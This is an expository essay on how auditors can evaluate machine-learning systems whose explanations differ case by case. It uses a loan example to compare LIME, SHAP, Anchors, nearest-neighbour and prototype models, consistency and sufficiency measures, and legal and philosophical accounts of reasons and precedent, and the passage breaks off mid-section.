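# Auditing systems whose rationale changes with every input

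## What does it mean for a system's rationale to change with every input?

Automated systems now decide, or help people decide, who gets a loan, which job applications a manager reads and which messages a platform blocks. Many of these systems give a reason for each decision. A decision's rationale is the reason for it that the system gives or that someone else works out. Applicants need rationales to contest an outcome. Overseers, whether regulators or a company's own reviewers, need them to judge whether the system as a whole behaves acceptably. That judgment is fairly easy when every rationale comes from one rule that a person can read. Some systems have no such rule, and it is much less clear what an overseer can learn from a thousand of their rationales.

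Suppose a lender decides on three loan applications and gives each applicant a reason. Anna earns $22,000 a year and spends 10% of it on debt payments. The lender refuses her because her income is below $25,000. Boris earns $60,000 but spends 48% of it on debt payments, and the lender refuses him because his debt payments exceed 40% of his income. Clara earns $48,000, spends 20% of it on debt payments and gets the loan because both figures are within the limits. Each applicant has received a different reason, and whether that is a concern depends on what produced the reasons.

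### One rule, or none

The lender may be using a small decision tree, which is a set of yes-or-no tests arranged in branches. The first test refuses anyone who earns less than $25,000. The second refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, and everyone else gets the loan. Anna, Boris and Clara leave the tree at different points, and each one's reason is the list of tests along the way. All the reasons follow from one sentence: lend to anyone who earns at least $25,000 and spends at most 40% of their income on debt payments. Such a sentence is a fixed rule, meaning a statement short enough to read that gives the system's decision for every input. An overseer who has the rule hardly needs the individual reasons.

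Readable models of this kind exist in lending research. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Chen, Lin and colleagues answered a public challenge from the credit-scoring company FICO with a model whose every part can be inspected, and they derived the reasons for individual applicants from it. In an example from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the model rates one applicant as high risk, and the reason is a short list of conditions. All 700 earlier cases that meet the same conditions also get a high-risk rating.

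Now suppose the lender uses a neural network with several hundred inputs, and a separate program writes each letter, citing the few inputs that most affected the result. Anna, Boris and Clara could receive the same letters as before. The next morning Daniel applies, also earning $22,000 and also spending 10% of it on debt. He gets the loan, and his letter gives eleven years with the same employer as the reason. The network allows this outcome, which the tree rules out. Anna's reason explained only her own application, and nobody can write down on a page when a low income decides a case and when something else outweighs it.

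A neural network is still a fixed function whose millions of parameters determine an output for every possible input. In that sense it has a rule, but not one that anyone could read. Readability comes in degrees. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, illustrate this with decision trees, noting that a person can understand a small tree as a whole but can follow a large one only one path at a time. *ReasonX* (2026) likewise counts decision trees as intelligible unless they are large. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, offer a method that finds a short reason for a single prediction even when a tree representing the whole model would be too large to handle. Short reasons for individual predictions therefore don't show that the model as a whole follows a short rule.

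### Systems that give a new reason each time

Statisticians have long removed useless variables from a model once, for all inputs. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, call this static selection and contrast it with dynamic selection, where the choice is made anew for each input and a feature that is irrelevant to one case can decide another. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early dynamic system out of two neural networks. One picks a few words from a text, and the other predicts from those words alone. If the system predicts that a beer review gives five stars for appearance, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that highlight a few facts in a job application or medical file but leave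 the decision to a manager or doctor. They distinguish a reader who takes the highlighted facts at face value from one who also considers why the algorithm picked them.

Other systems produce a small formula for each case. A linear model multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, and ordinarily the weights are the same for everyone. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a deep network whose output is itself a set of weights, so that every case gets its own linear model:

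score(x) = w₁(x)·x₁ + w₂(x)·x₂ + … + w₀(x)

Anyone can check a feature's contribution, which is its weight times its value. But each weight depends on the input, as the "(x)" after it indicates, so debt might carry three times the weight for Boris that it carries for Clara, and the network that set those weights is as opaque as any other. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) produce the same kind of output differently. They fit one linear model to the predictions of a large pretrained model over the whole dataset, look up the stored cases most similar to the new one, fit a second linear model to the errors that remain on those cases, and add the two models together.

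A system can also decide by resemblance alone. In the simplest version, it finds the past case on file nearest to the new application and repeats its outcome. Boris's reason would then be the most similar borrower on file, who defaulted. Such a reason contains no condition to check, and its meaning depends on how the system measures nearness. Dasgupta and colleagues note that, without seeing the whole file, a reader cannot easily tell whether a stored case is also the nearest one to another applicant.

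Language models can generate reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences. A user can prompt the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or to explain the answer afterward. The model has no fixed list of permitted reasons, so its explanation for Anna could mention the rent in her city, and its explanation for the next applicant could mention a gap in employment. Two explanations may also describe the same consideration in different words, a problem that feature lists and weights do not have.

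The last kind is the monitor, a second system that reads a model's output or reasoning and judges it case by case. Many monitors are language models themselves and return a verdict with a justification. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) represents each verdict as a small rule with a "because" part and a "despite" part. For example, a message might count as harmful because it contains instructions for a break-in, despite being framed as fiction. Since the monitor also gives a new reason each time, overseers who rely on it face the same question about the monitor as about the system it watches.

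### Explaining one case and explaining the system

A local explanation accounts for why a system decided one case as it did, while a global explanation covers the system's behaviour in general. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the system well over all the inputs on which people mean to use it. It defines a local explanation as a simple model that has to do so only within some distance r of a particular case.

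Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, put the distinction in terms of probability, with a loan model as their illustration. Choose a set K of features. Its local relevance for applicant x is the chance that another applicant z, drawn at random from those who match x on K, gets the same decision:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z and x agree on K )

Global relevance is the average of that chance over all applicants x. In the lender's small tree, income alone has a local relevance of 1 for Anna, since the tree refuses everyone who earns $22,000. Suppose that 30% of applicants above the income limit break the debt limit, whatever they earn. The local relevance of income alone is then 0.7 for Clara and 0.3 for Boris. If a tenth of all applicants earn less than $25,000, the global relevance of income is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.62, so income explains the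 tree as a whole rather poorly even though it fully explains Anna's refusal.

Most methods for producing local explanations query the system without looking inside it. Many give an attribution, which is a score for each feature's part in the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. The user has to choose how to measure closeness, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation's accuracy near one case does not carry over to the model as a whole.

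SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the lender's network predicts a 70% chance of repayment on average and 40% for Boris, and that only income and debt matter. Learning Boris's income moves the expected prediction from 70% to 80%, and then learning his debt moves it to 40%. In the opposite order, debt moves it from 70% to 38% and income moves it from 38% to 40%. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so income scores +6 points and debt scores −36. These add up to −30, the difference between Boris's prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this averaging gives scores that add up to the output, assign nothing to an absent feature and never fall when a feature's effect grows. The proof assumes some way of computing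 a prediction when a feature is unknown. There are several, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice affects the result.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later proposed a method that explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. *Anchors* (2018) defines an anchor as a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output, with the threshold set at 95%. Among the rules that meet this threshold, the method prefers the one that covers the most cases. They wanted to address a weakness of LIME, which may credit "not" with a positive effect in a sentence containing "not bad", so that a reader could wrongly expect the same effect in "not good". An anchor's conditions show where it applies. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was a FICO credit score of at most 649, which led to the prediction "bad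 loan". Another was a score between 649 and 699 together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000, which led to "good loan". Neither anchor covers a $15,000 loan at a score of 680, so they don't show what the model would predict for it.

### Built in, or worked out afterwards

LIME, SHAP and Anchors explain a model that already exists, and the model would decide the same way without them. In the beer-review system, by contrast, the predicting network receives only the selected words, so the stated reason takes part in the decision. Treviso and Martins argue that this arrangement favours faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant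 will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against taking built-in reasons on trust. Researchers once regarded attention weights, the numbers by which a network gives some words more influence than others, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Even a sound built-in reason may cover only the last step. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients produce the score but do not show how each feature affected the choice of neighbours or the fitting of the coefficients. Similarly, readers of the beer reviews can see which words were picked but not why.

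Language models do not fit neatly on either side. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, with no separate access to how the answer was produced, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. A chain of thought can therefore influence an answer and still explain it poorly.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An overseer can apply this standard without examining the model's internals, but it is somewhat generous, because an explanation that names something that usually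 occurs with the real cause would often pass.

### What an overseer might do with the reasons

The provider is the party that runs a system and issues its explanations. An auditor checks the system from outside, with whatever access the provider or the law grants. The LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues distinguishes trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and most of an auditor's work concerns the model. Case-by-case reasons could help with that work in three ways.

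An auditor can compare the explanations for different decisions. Anna, who was refused, could object that she and Daniel, who was approved, both earn $22,000, yet income counted as decisive only for her. Such comparisons could expose unequal treatment or help an applicant argue from a similar case that succeeded, but they require knowing whether Anna's reason applies to Daniel. It does if the reason is an anchor, "income below $25,000", but if it is a score of −20 for income, the auditor can't tell from the score whether it applies to him.

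An auditor can also aggregate many reasons into an account of what the system relies on. This can reveal a pattern that no single letter shows, such as a postcode that turns up in a third of all refusals. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis a model was meant to predict. Accuracy figures would not expose a model that had learned to use the ID number, but explanations listing it would. One simple method is to average the size of each feature's contribution over all cases, as Kadra and colleagues suggest for their per-case linear models. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* instead merges a judge's "because" and "despite" rules into one structure.

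Certifying a system means vouching for its behavior in cases that nobody has examined. Before a lender's system goes into use, for example, a regulator may want assurance that it will never refuse a loan because of age. A more modest certificate would cover the explanations themselves. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) describes the basic check, which is whether a local explanation is accurate throughout the region it is meant to describe. An auditor who has the lender's small decision tree can read it to check whether age could ever lead to a refusal. With the network, the auditor has only the explanations the provider issued and any further queries the provider allows, and must state how far beyond those cases the certificate applies.

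## When do two case-specific explanations contradict each other?

Anna, who was refused a loan because of her income, objects that Daniel got one on the same income. His loan doesn't contradict the lender's reason if that reason applies only to her, but if it applies to everyone who earns less than $25,000, the lender has not followed it. So someone has to decide which cases each explanation covers before an auditor can call two of them contradictory. Legal scholars and moral philosophers have argued for decades about how widely reasons apply, and computer scientists have more recently tried to measure it.

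### Reasons as commitments

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. In a passage quoted in *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023), he describes what people typically provide as "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself". Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast. That reason implies that the person carries an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. Courts also give reasons that apply beyond the case they are deciding. The US Supreme Court held that segregated schools in Topeka, Kansas, were unconstitutional because separate schools are inherently unequal, and that reason covered every segregated public school in the country.

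A person who gives a reason is then, in Schauer's phrase, "presumptively committed" to it. Someone who donates to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa can expect a friend to ask for a gift to another charity that does the same. The donor may decline, perhaps because the charities differ in some other way or because the money has run out, but owes the friend an answer. In court, Schauer thinks, an earlier reason at the very least shifts the burden of argument onto the lawyer who wants to escape it. Judges don't always keep such commitments, and lawyers call a decision unprincipled when the court was never willing to follow its own reason. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it, but it later declined to apply that reasoning to every racially restrictive will or contract.

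On this view, Anna's letter presumptively commits the lender to refusing everyone who earns less than $25,000, so the lender has to explain Daniel's loan. It can point to his eleven years with one employer, but that reason applies to other applicants too. If Elena earns $23,000 and has held the same job for fourteen years, she can now ask the lender to overlook her income as well. A system that gives a new reason in every letter therefore keeps adding commitments for the auditor to check. Varying the reasons does no harm in itself, provided the lender keeps all the commitments or can justify the exceptions.

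Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify a difficulty in extending this from courts to machines. They argue that giving reasons serves its legal purposes mostly by affecting a human decision maker, who takes more care and worries about reputation and review. In the lender's case, one program decides and another writes the letter, so Anna's letter has no effect on the network's decision about Daniel. The lender can still accept the commitment, but it would then have to find out whether the network's decisions are consistent with it.

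### Reasons that change sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that a reason has to carry over from one case to the next. His position rests on what he calls the holism of reasons: a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another and count against the act in a third. Ordinarily, if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, because the drug has reversed what the appearance is evidence for, not merely outweighed it.

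Particularists have terms for the surrounding facts that determine whether a consideration counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The humour may be a reason to make the remark, but only if the audience is receptive, so the audience's mood is an "enabler". If the remark would also offend, the offence may be a "defeater", which means the humour is no longer a reason to make it.

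Daniel's long employment could be a defeater in this sense. Perhaps low income matters to the lender only as a sign of unstable earnings, and Daniel's low income isn't such a sign. The same consideration could even favor one applicant and count against another. A small car loan might help an applicant with no other repayment record and hurt one whose debts already take half her income. Two letters that described the loan as a plus for the first and a minus for the second would not contradict each other, and a particularist would expect a careful loan officer to write such letters.

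Dancy still requires consistency, but he observes that beliefs are consistent if they can all be true together, and he sees no reason to demand more of moral reasons. "Low income counted against Anna" and "low income did not count against Daniel" are consistent by this standard. Dancy also considers what is required of someone who judges two similar cases differently. A generalist, who thinks that moral judgement depends on principles, might demand a principle that separates the cases. A particularist might demand only some reason for the difference, and some people would accept that there is a relevant difference even if nobody can identify it.

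The weakest of these standards is nearly useless to an auditor, because a network that computes a fixed function never treats two applicants differently unless their inputs differ, and with several hundred inputs almost any two applicants will differ somewhere. Requiring a stated reason is a stronger standard, but a provider can easily meet it. In discussing people who make exceptions in their own favour, Dancy himself grants that one can always find some difference between the case at hand and a plain duty.

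One useful warning from particularism is that an apparent contradiction may come from facts the auditor lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fits small decision trees to judges' bail decisions and looks for decisions that seem incompatible with a judge's usual reasoning. It traces one such case to information that the judge had and the dataset lacked. Such gaps can easily arise. One bail form, for instance, records a defendant's claim to have missed court because of being in custody elsewhere, which a table of charges and past absences might well omit.

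Holism is also compatible with rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, generalists reply that somebody might be able to write down all the reasons together with their enablers and defeaters. For example, "Refuse anyone who earns less than $25,000, unless they have held the same job for ten years" is still a rule, although it lets the importance of income vary. The lender's network contains something like this, but too long for anyone to read. A near equivalent in moral philosophy is a complete list pairing every possible situation with its moral verdict. Generalists and their opponents generally refuse to call such a list a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. An auditor could refuse to call the network's parameters a principle for much the same reasons.

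If no such list can be written, particularists face a harder problem. Berker (2007) argues that they are left without a coherent notion of a reason, because they hold that no finite statement can capture when a feature provides a reason or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Saying that a feature "counts against" something then means little, and the same objection applies to Anna's letter. If low income can count for, against or not at all, and nobody can say how it combined with everything else, being told that it counted against her tells her very little.

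Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position called weak particularism, on which some considerations always count the same way and others count for or against depending on the case. A lender could similarly declare that a missed repayment always counts against an applicant, while the role of income depends on the case. An auditor could then hold the lender to the first claim without expecting income to count the same way every time.

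### Two ways to measure a clash

Dasgupta and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with two probabilities, consistency and sufficiency. Their example is a system that labels landscape photographs by habitat. Suppose it labels one picture "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Another picture with the same explanation should get the same label, and consistency is the probability that it does. A picture that contains a zebra but gets a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree", should also be labelled "savannah", because the first explanation implies that a zebra is enough for the label. Sufficiency is the probability that a picture containing a zebra gets that label, whatever its explanation.

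Write f(x) for the decision on case x and e(x) for its explanation, and draw another case x′ at random from the cases that arise in practice. Then:

consistency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ )

Averaging either quantity over all cases gives a figure for the whole system. The two quantities can differ. Suppose 100 photographs contain a zebra. The system gives the zebra as its explanation for 60 of them, labelling 54 "savannah" and 6 "grassland". It explains the other 40 differently and labels 26 of them "savannah". For a photograph labelled "savannah" with the zebra explanation, consistency is 54 out of 60, or 0.9. Sufficiency is calculated over all 100 photographs, of which 80 are labelled "savannah", so it is 0.8. With other numbers, sufficiency could be higher than consistency.

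Consistency is measured only among people who received the same explanation, so it doesn't cover Anna and Daniel. Sufficiency does, because Anna's explanation, "income below $25,000", also applies to Daniel, whatever explanation he received himself. Sufficiency is also closer to Schauer's commitment, and a presumptive commitment would correspond to a sufficiency somewhat below 1. It has the same form as the local relevance that Koriche and Bounia define for a set of features, if the explanation consists of those features and their values.

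Two different reasons can apply to one applicant without contradicting each other. Under the lender's small tree, someone who earns $20,000 and spends half of it on debt payments is refused for low income. Boris's reason, debt payments above 40% of income, applies to this person too, and would also lead us to expect refusal. There is a contradiction only if an explanation covers both cases but the decisions differ.

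An auditor can't tell from the figures whether an exception is justified. If "income below $25,000" has a sufficiency of 0.95, the 5% of those applicants who were approved might all have long-standing jobs, or they might all belong to one ethnic group. Citing a probability also wouldn't give the friend in Schauer's example the answer that the donor owes.

Both measures also depend on who applies. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that explanations of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They describe their subject as faithfulness, but they measure whether explanations and decisions agree across a population, which can happen even when the explanation gives the wrong cause. Suppose the network refuses everyone below a certain income, and all current applicants from one housing estate fall below it. A letter giving the estate as the reason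 for refusal would have perfect sufficiency until a resident with a high enough income applied.

### Guessing the decision from the explanation

There is another way to read consistency. Picture someone who sees only the explanation and has to guess the decision. This person knows from experience how often each decision accompanies each explanation, and guesses at random in those proportions. Given "contains a zebra" in the example above, the guess is "savannah" nine times in ten and "grassland" otherwise. It is correct with probability

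0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Averaging consistency over the same 60 pictures gives the same sum, since nine-tenths of them are savannah pictures with a consistency of 0.9 and one-tenth are grassland pictures with a consistency of 0.1. A system's overall consistency equals this guesser's accuracy because guessing in proportion amounts to drawing another case with the same explanation and repeating its decision.

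The best possible guesser would always say "savannah" and be right 90% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the random guesser's error rate is always between one and two times the best guesser's. Here the random guesser is wrong 18% of the time and the best guesser 10%. An auditor who knows only that consistency is 0.82 can therefore conclude that the best guesser would be wrong between 9% and 18% of the time.

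Consistency in this sense is easy to achieve. A letter that only restated the decision would let anyone guess it perfectly. So would a letter that repeated the applicant's entire file, if no two files were alike, because no other case would share that explanation. Some opponents of holism in moral philosophy face a version of this second problem when they propose combining every enabler and defeater into one large reason, and critics reply that such a reason would seldom recur. Perfect consistency is informative only when different cases share explanations, and the extent of that sharing also determines how many cases an auditor must see to estimate consistency.

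### What each method guarantees

Decision trees are the simplest case. The path of tests that explains a decision applies only to the applicants who reach the same endpoint, and they all receive that explanation, so consistency and sufficiency are equal. If the tree itself makes the decisions, both are 1. If the tree is fitted to a network's decisions, both fall below 1 to the extent that the network decides differently for applicants who share an endpoint. An endpoint where the network refuses 90% of applicants and approves the rest contributes 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

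An anchor also covers a definite set of cases, since anyone can check whether a case meets its conditions. The Anchors method calls an anchor's sufficiency its precision and sets a 95% threshold for it. That threshold limits how much two opposed anchors can overlap. Suppose one anchor covers 2,000 applicants and predicts refusal, while another covers 1,000 and predicts approval. Any applicant covered by both must be an exception to one of them. At 95% precision, the first can have at most 100 exceptions and the second at most 50, so both can cover at most 150 of the same applicants. Daniel could be one of them even if both anchors meet the threshold.

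Consistency is a separate matter for anchors, because the method may give a covered applicant a different anchor. Dasgupta and colleagues find no immediate relation between the two figures. They treat highlighted text the same way, with the selected words as a condition that any other text either meets or doesn't.

LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, does not guarantee consistency. If it describes texts only by which words they contain, it gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same explanation, though a model that takes account of word order may classify them differently. Dasgupta and colleagues also construct a numerical example, in which a model outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign and 0 if they don't. The model outputs 1 for (2.5, 0.5) and 0 for (−2.5, 0.5), but LIME gives both pairs the same explanation, with an importance of 0.44 for the second number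 and none for the first. This happens because LIME's scores measure support for whichever output the model gave, judged from nearby points. A positive second number supports an output of 1 near the first pair and an output of 0 near the second, where the first number is negative.

SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed average. Boris's scores of +6 and −36 lead from an average of 70% to a prediction of 40%, so any other applicant with the same two scores must also have a prediction of 40% and get the same decision. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a program that divided Boris's −30 points between income and debt at random would also have it, as long as the scores still added up. The guarantee also covers only applicants whose scores all match. Anna and Daniel might both have −20 for income, but Daniel might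 also have a large positive score for long employment that offsets it.

A gradient, a common form of explanation for neural networks, shows how quickly the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Two applicants might each gain one percentage point of predicted repayment for every extra $1,000 of income, one starting from 40% and the other from 80%. Their gradients are equal, but their decisions probably differ. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient leaves a constant undetermined, so the explanation must also specify the level of the output. The per-case linear models of Kadra and colleagues have a similar gap if a letter to the applicant lists only the weights. The letter can close this gap by giving each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, along with the constant term.

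A nearest-neighbour system that repeats the stored outcome has a consistency of 1, since everyone who gets the same stored case gets the same decision. If a network makes the decision and somebody adds the stored case afterwards as an illustration, consistency may be below 1. Sufficiency depends on when a stored case applies to someone else. It could apply only to people for whom it is the nearest case on file, but nobody can check that without the file. Alternatively, it could apply to everyone within a maximum distance, so the defaulter in Boris's explanation would work like an anchor and cover even people who are closer to some other borrower.

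A provider can also explain a refusal by giving the most similar possible application that the system would have approved. This implies that the system would refuse every application more similar to the applicant's own, so approval of any one of those would show that the explanation was wrong.

### When nobody has said which cases are covered

The formula for sufficiency uses the phrase "applies to", which has no settled meaning for LIME, SHAP and gradients. Their scores describe how the model behaves around one case, and the explanation usually doesn't show where that description stops being accurate. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore analyse only the consistency of these methods.

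If an explanation doesn't state which applicants it covers, an auditor could try setting the boundary. Suppose Anna's explanation is a set of scores with income at −20, and the auditor applies it to everyone whose income is within $1,000 of hers. If there are 50 such applicants and the network refused 45, sufficiency is 0.9. Widening the band to $10,000 might raise the total to 400 applicants, 240 of them refused, which lowers sufficiency to 0.6. If the auditor counts only applicants with exactly Anna's scores, sufficiency becomes consistency, which SHAP guarantees to be 1. All three figures describe the same explanation and the same network, and the auditor has no basis for preferring one. The lender can also reply to any awkward comparison that Anna's explanation was never meant to cover Daniel.

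Reasons written by language models can have this problem too. "Her income is low for a city with such high rents" clearly applies to some other applicants, but two auditors could disagree about which incomes are low and which rents are high. Dasgupta and colleagues also require that whether an explanation applies depend only on the case, not on the decision. This rules out more evasive wording such as "insufficient creditworthiness" if the only way to tell whether it applies to someone is to check whether the lender refused that person. Such an explanation would have perfect sufficiency by definition, but it wouldn't constrain the lender's decisions.

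A provider can remove the ambiguity by attaching conditions to each explanation, as Anchors does. The provider can also make those conditions very narrow. If Anna's letter applied only to people who earn between $21,500 and $22,500, have been in their job for less than two years and live in her postcode, it would not apply to Daniel, and the auditor might never find anyone else who met the conditions.

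## Can decided cases take the place of a rule?

Nobody can write out the rule inside the lender's neural network, but the lender has a file of decided applications. Courts in common-law countries such as England rely largely on past decisions, each of which limits how judges may decide later cases. If the lender's past decisions limited its later ones in the same way, an auditor could check new decisions against the file instead of against a rule. Whether that works depends on how the system compares a new case with the old ones.

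### Deciding by resemblance

A nearest-neighbour model copies the outcome of the closest case on file, or takes a vote among the closest few. Suppose the lender measures income in thousands of dollars and debt payments as a percentage of income, which puts Boris at (60, 48). One earlier borrower, at (62, 30), repaid, and another, at (45, 47), defaulted. The straight-line distance from Boris is √(2² + 18²), or about 18.1, to the first and √(15² + 1²), or about 15.0, to the second. The lender therefore refuses Boris and cites the borrower who defaulted. If it gave income twice the weight, the distances would be about 18.4 and 30.0, and Boris would get the loan. In either case, the lender would cite a real borrower in its letter without mentioning the choice of scale that decided the outcome.

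*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes supporters' arguments for explanations of this kind. The explanations are simple, people are used to reasoning by analogy, and the cited examples are real evidence because the model learned from them. But Boris can't tell from a stored case alone which resemblance counted against him.

Prototype models are more specific because they compare parts of a case. The best known is ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019. Each of its prototypes is a list of numbers that represents one small patch of a training image. A neural network turns a new image into a grid of lists of the same kind. For each prototype, the model finds the closest match in the grid and records how similar it is. It then computes a score for each class by adding up these similarities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The explanation shows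 the prototypes with the highest similarities beside the matching regions of the new image.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, work through an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. For convenience they label the prototypes emperor beak, emperor neck patch, black back with white belly, royal beak and royal crest. One image has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, in that order, which give these scores:

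emperor = 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 + 0×8 + 0×2 = 47

royal = 0×1 + 0×3 + 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115

The model classifies the first image as a royal penguin, and an explanation that shows only the strongest prototype shows the royal beak. A second image has similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal score is still 115, but the emperor score rises to 137, so the model classifies this image as an emperor penguin. The royal beak is still the strongest prototype, so the explanation is the same even though the classification has changed. In Dasgupta and colleagues' terms, the explanation's consistency is below 1, even though the prototypes do produce the decision.

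A longer list of prototypes would help. Soria and colleagues calculated how many prototypes an explanation would have to list, starting with the strongest, to rule out every other answer. The average was about 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for car models and 239 for a collection of 200 bird species, so the ten strongest were usually too few. For the birds, the average was 217 when the model was right and 352 when it was wrong. This is a worst-case standard, because it counts every combination of similarities that the explanation leaves open, including some that perhaps no photograph would produce. A short explanation could fail this standard even if the model gave the same answer in nearly every case that fit the explanation. But an auditor who wants a guarantee that no other answer was possible has to read hundreds of prototypes for each bird photograph.

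### Whether a prototype keeps its meaning

The penguin example assumes that the royal-beak prototype always responds to beaks. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on the same collection of bird images, in which people had marked the positions of 15 body parts. For every test image of a prototype's own species, they drew a box around the spot where the prototype matched best and noted which parts lay inside it. A prototype passed if the same part was inside the box in at least 80% of the images.

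Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, depending on which of five neural networks processed the images. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo consistently matched the head, while another matched the wing in some images and the belly or feet in others. Huang and colleagues also added random noise to the images, and on average a ProtoPNet prototype stayed on the same parts in only 54% to 60% of them. Their redesigned model did better on both tests, and 56.5% to 72.0% of its prototypes kept to one part. It was also more accurate than ProtoPNet in these experiments.

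Later models have made uneven progress. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compare several on the same bird test, partly with figures from earlier papers:

| Model | Prototypes that keep to one part | Matches that survive noise |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| PIP-Net (2023) | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| OPAL (2026) | 50.5% | 75.9% |

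LucidPPN's lead on the first measure may come from a second model that had already divided the birds into parts. Even so, more than a quarter of its prototypes fail. PIP-Net's figures may also depend on how many images are checked for each prototype. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that PIP-Net's original study examined only the ten training images nearest to each prototype, and finds that the prototypes keep to one part much less reliably beyond those ten.

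A prototype can fail this test and still have a stable meaning. One that responds to any striped texture, for example, would match different body parts in different birds. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* found that ProtoPNet mostly learned low-level image traits like this instead of parts. But a reader who sees a picture of a wing still has to guess that the stripes matter. In a study reported in *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants tried to find the region of a new image that matched a prototype. They chose correctly 69% of the time for the paper's new model and 60% for PIP-Net. Both results are better than chance, but people would still misread about a third of the citations.

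Some failures are more serious. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) changed images in ways no person could see, which made ProtoPNet find its prototypes in arbitrary places. In one example from *Diverse by Design* (2026), a ProtoPNet trained to detect forged faces had two prototypes on the cheek and eight on the background, although the model was right 93% of the time. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) explores a possible repair in which users flag a prototype that mixes two concepts and sort its images into two groups, from which the system makes two new prototypes.

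An auditor therefore cannot assume that two decisions citing the same prototype have anything recognisable in common. Loan files are easier to compare because "missed a payment" can mean the same thing in every file. Lawyers who argue from precedent also start with named facts, but they identify which side each fact favours, which the distance between cases does not show.

### At least as strong as the precedent

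The philosopher John Horty published two formal models of precedent in 2011. Both describe a case by its factors, which are relevant facts that are either present or absent and that each favour the same side in every case. In a loan decision, for example, a steady job and a long credit history favour approval, while high debt and a missed payment favour refusal.

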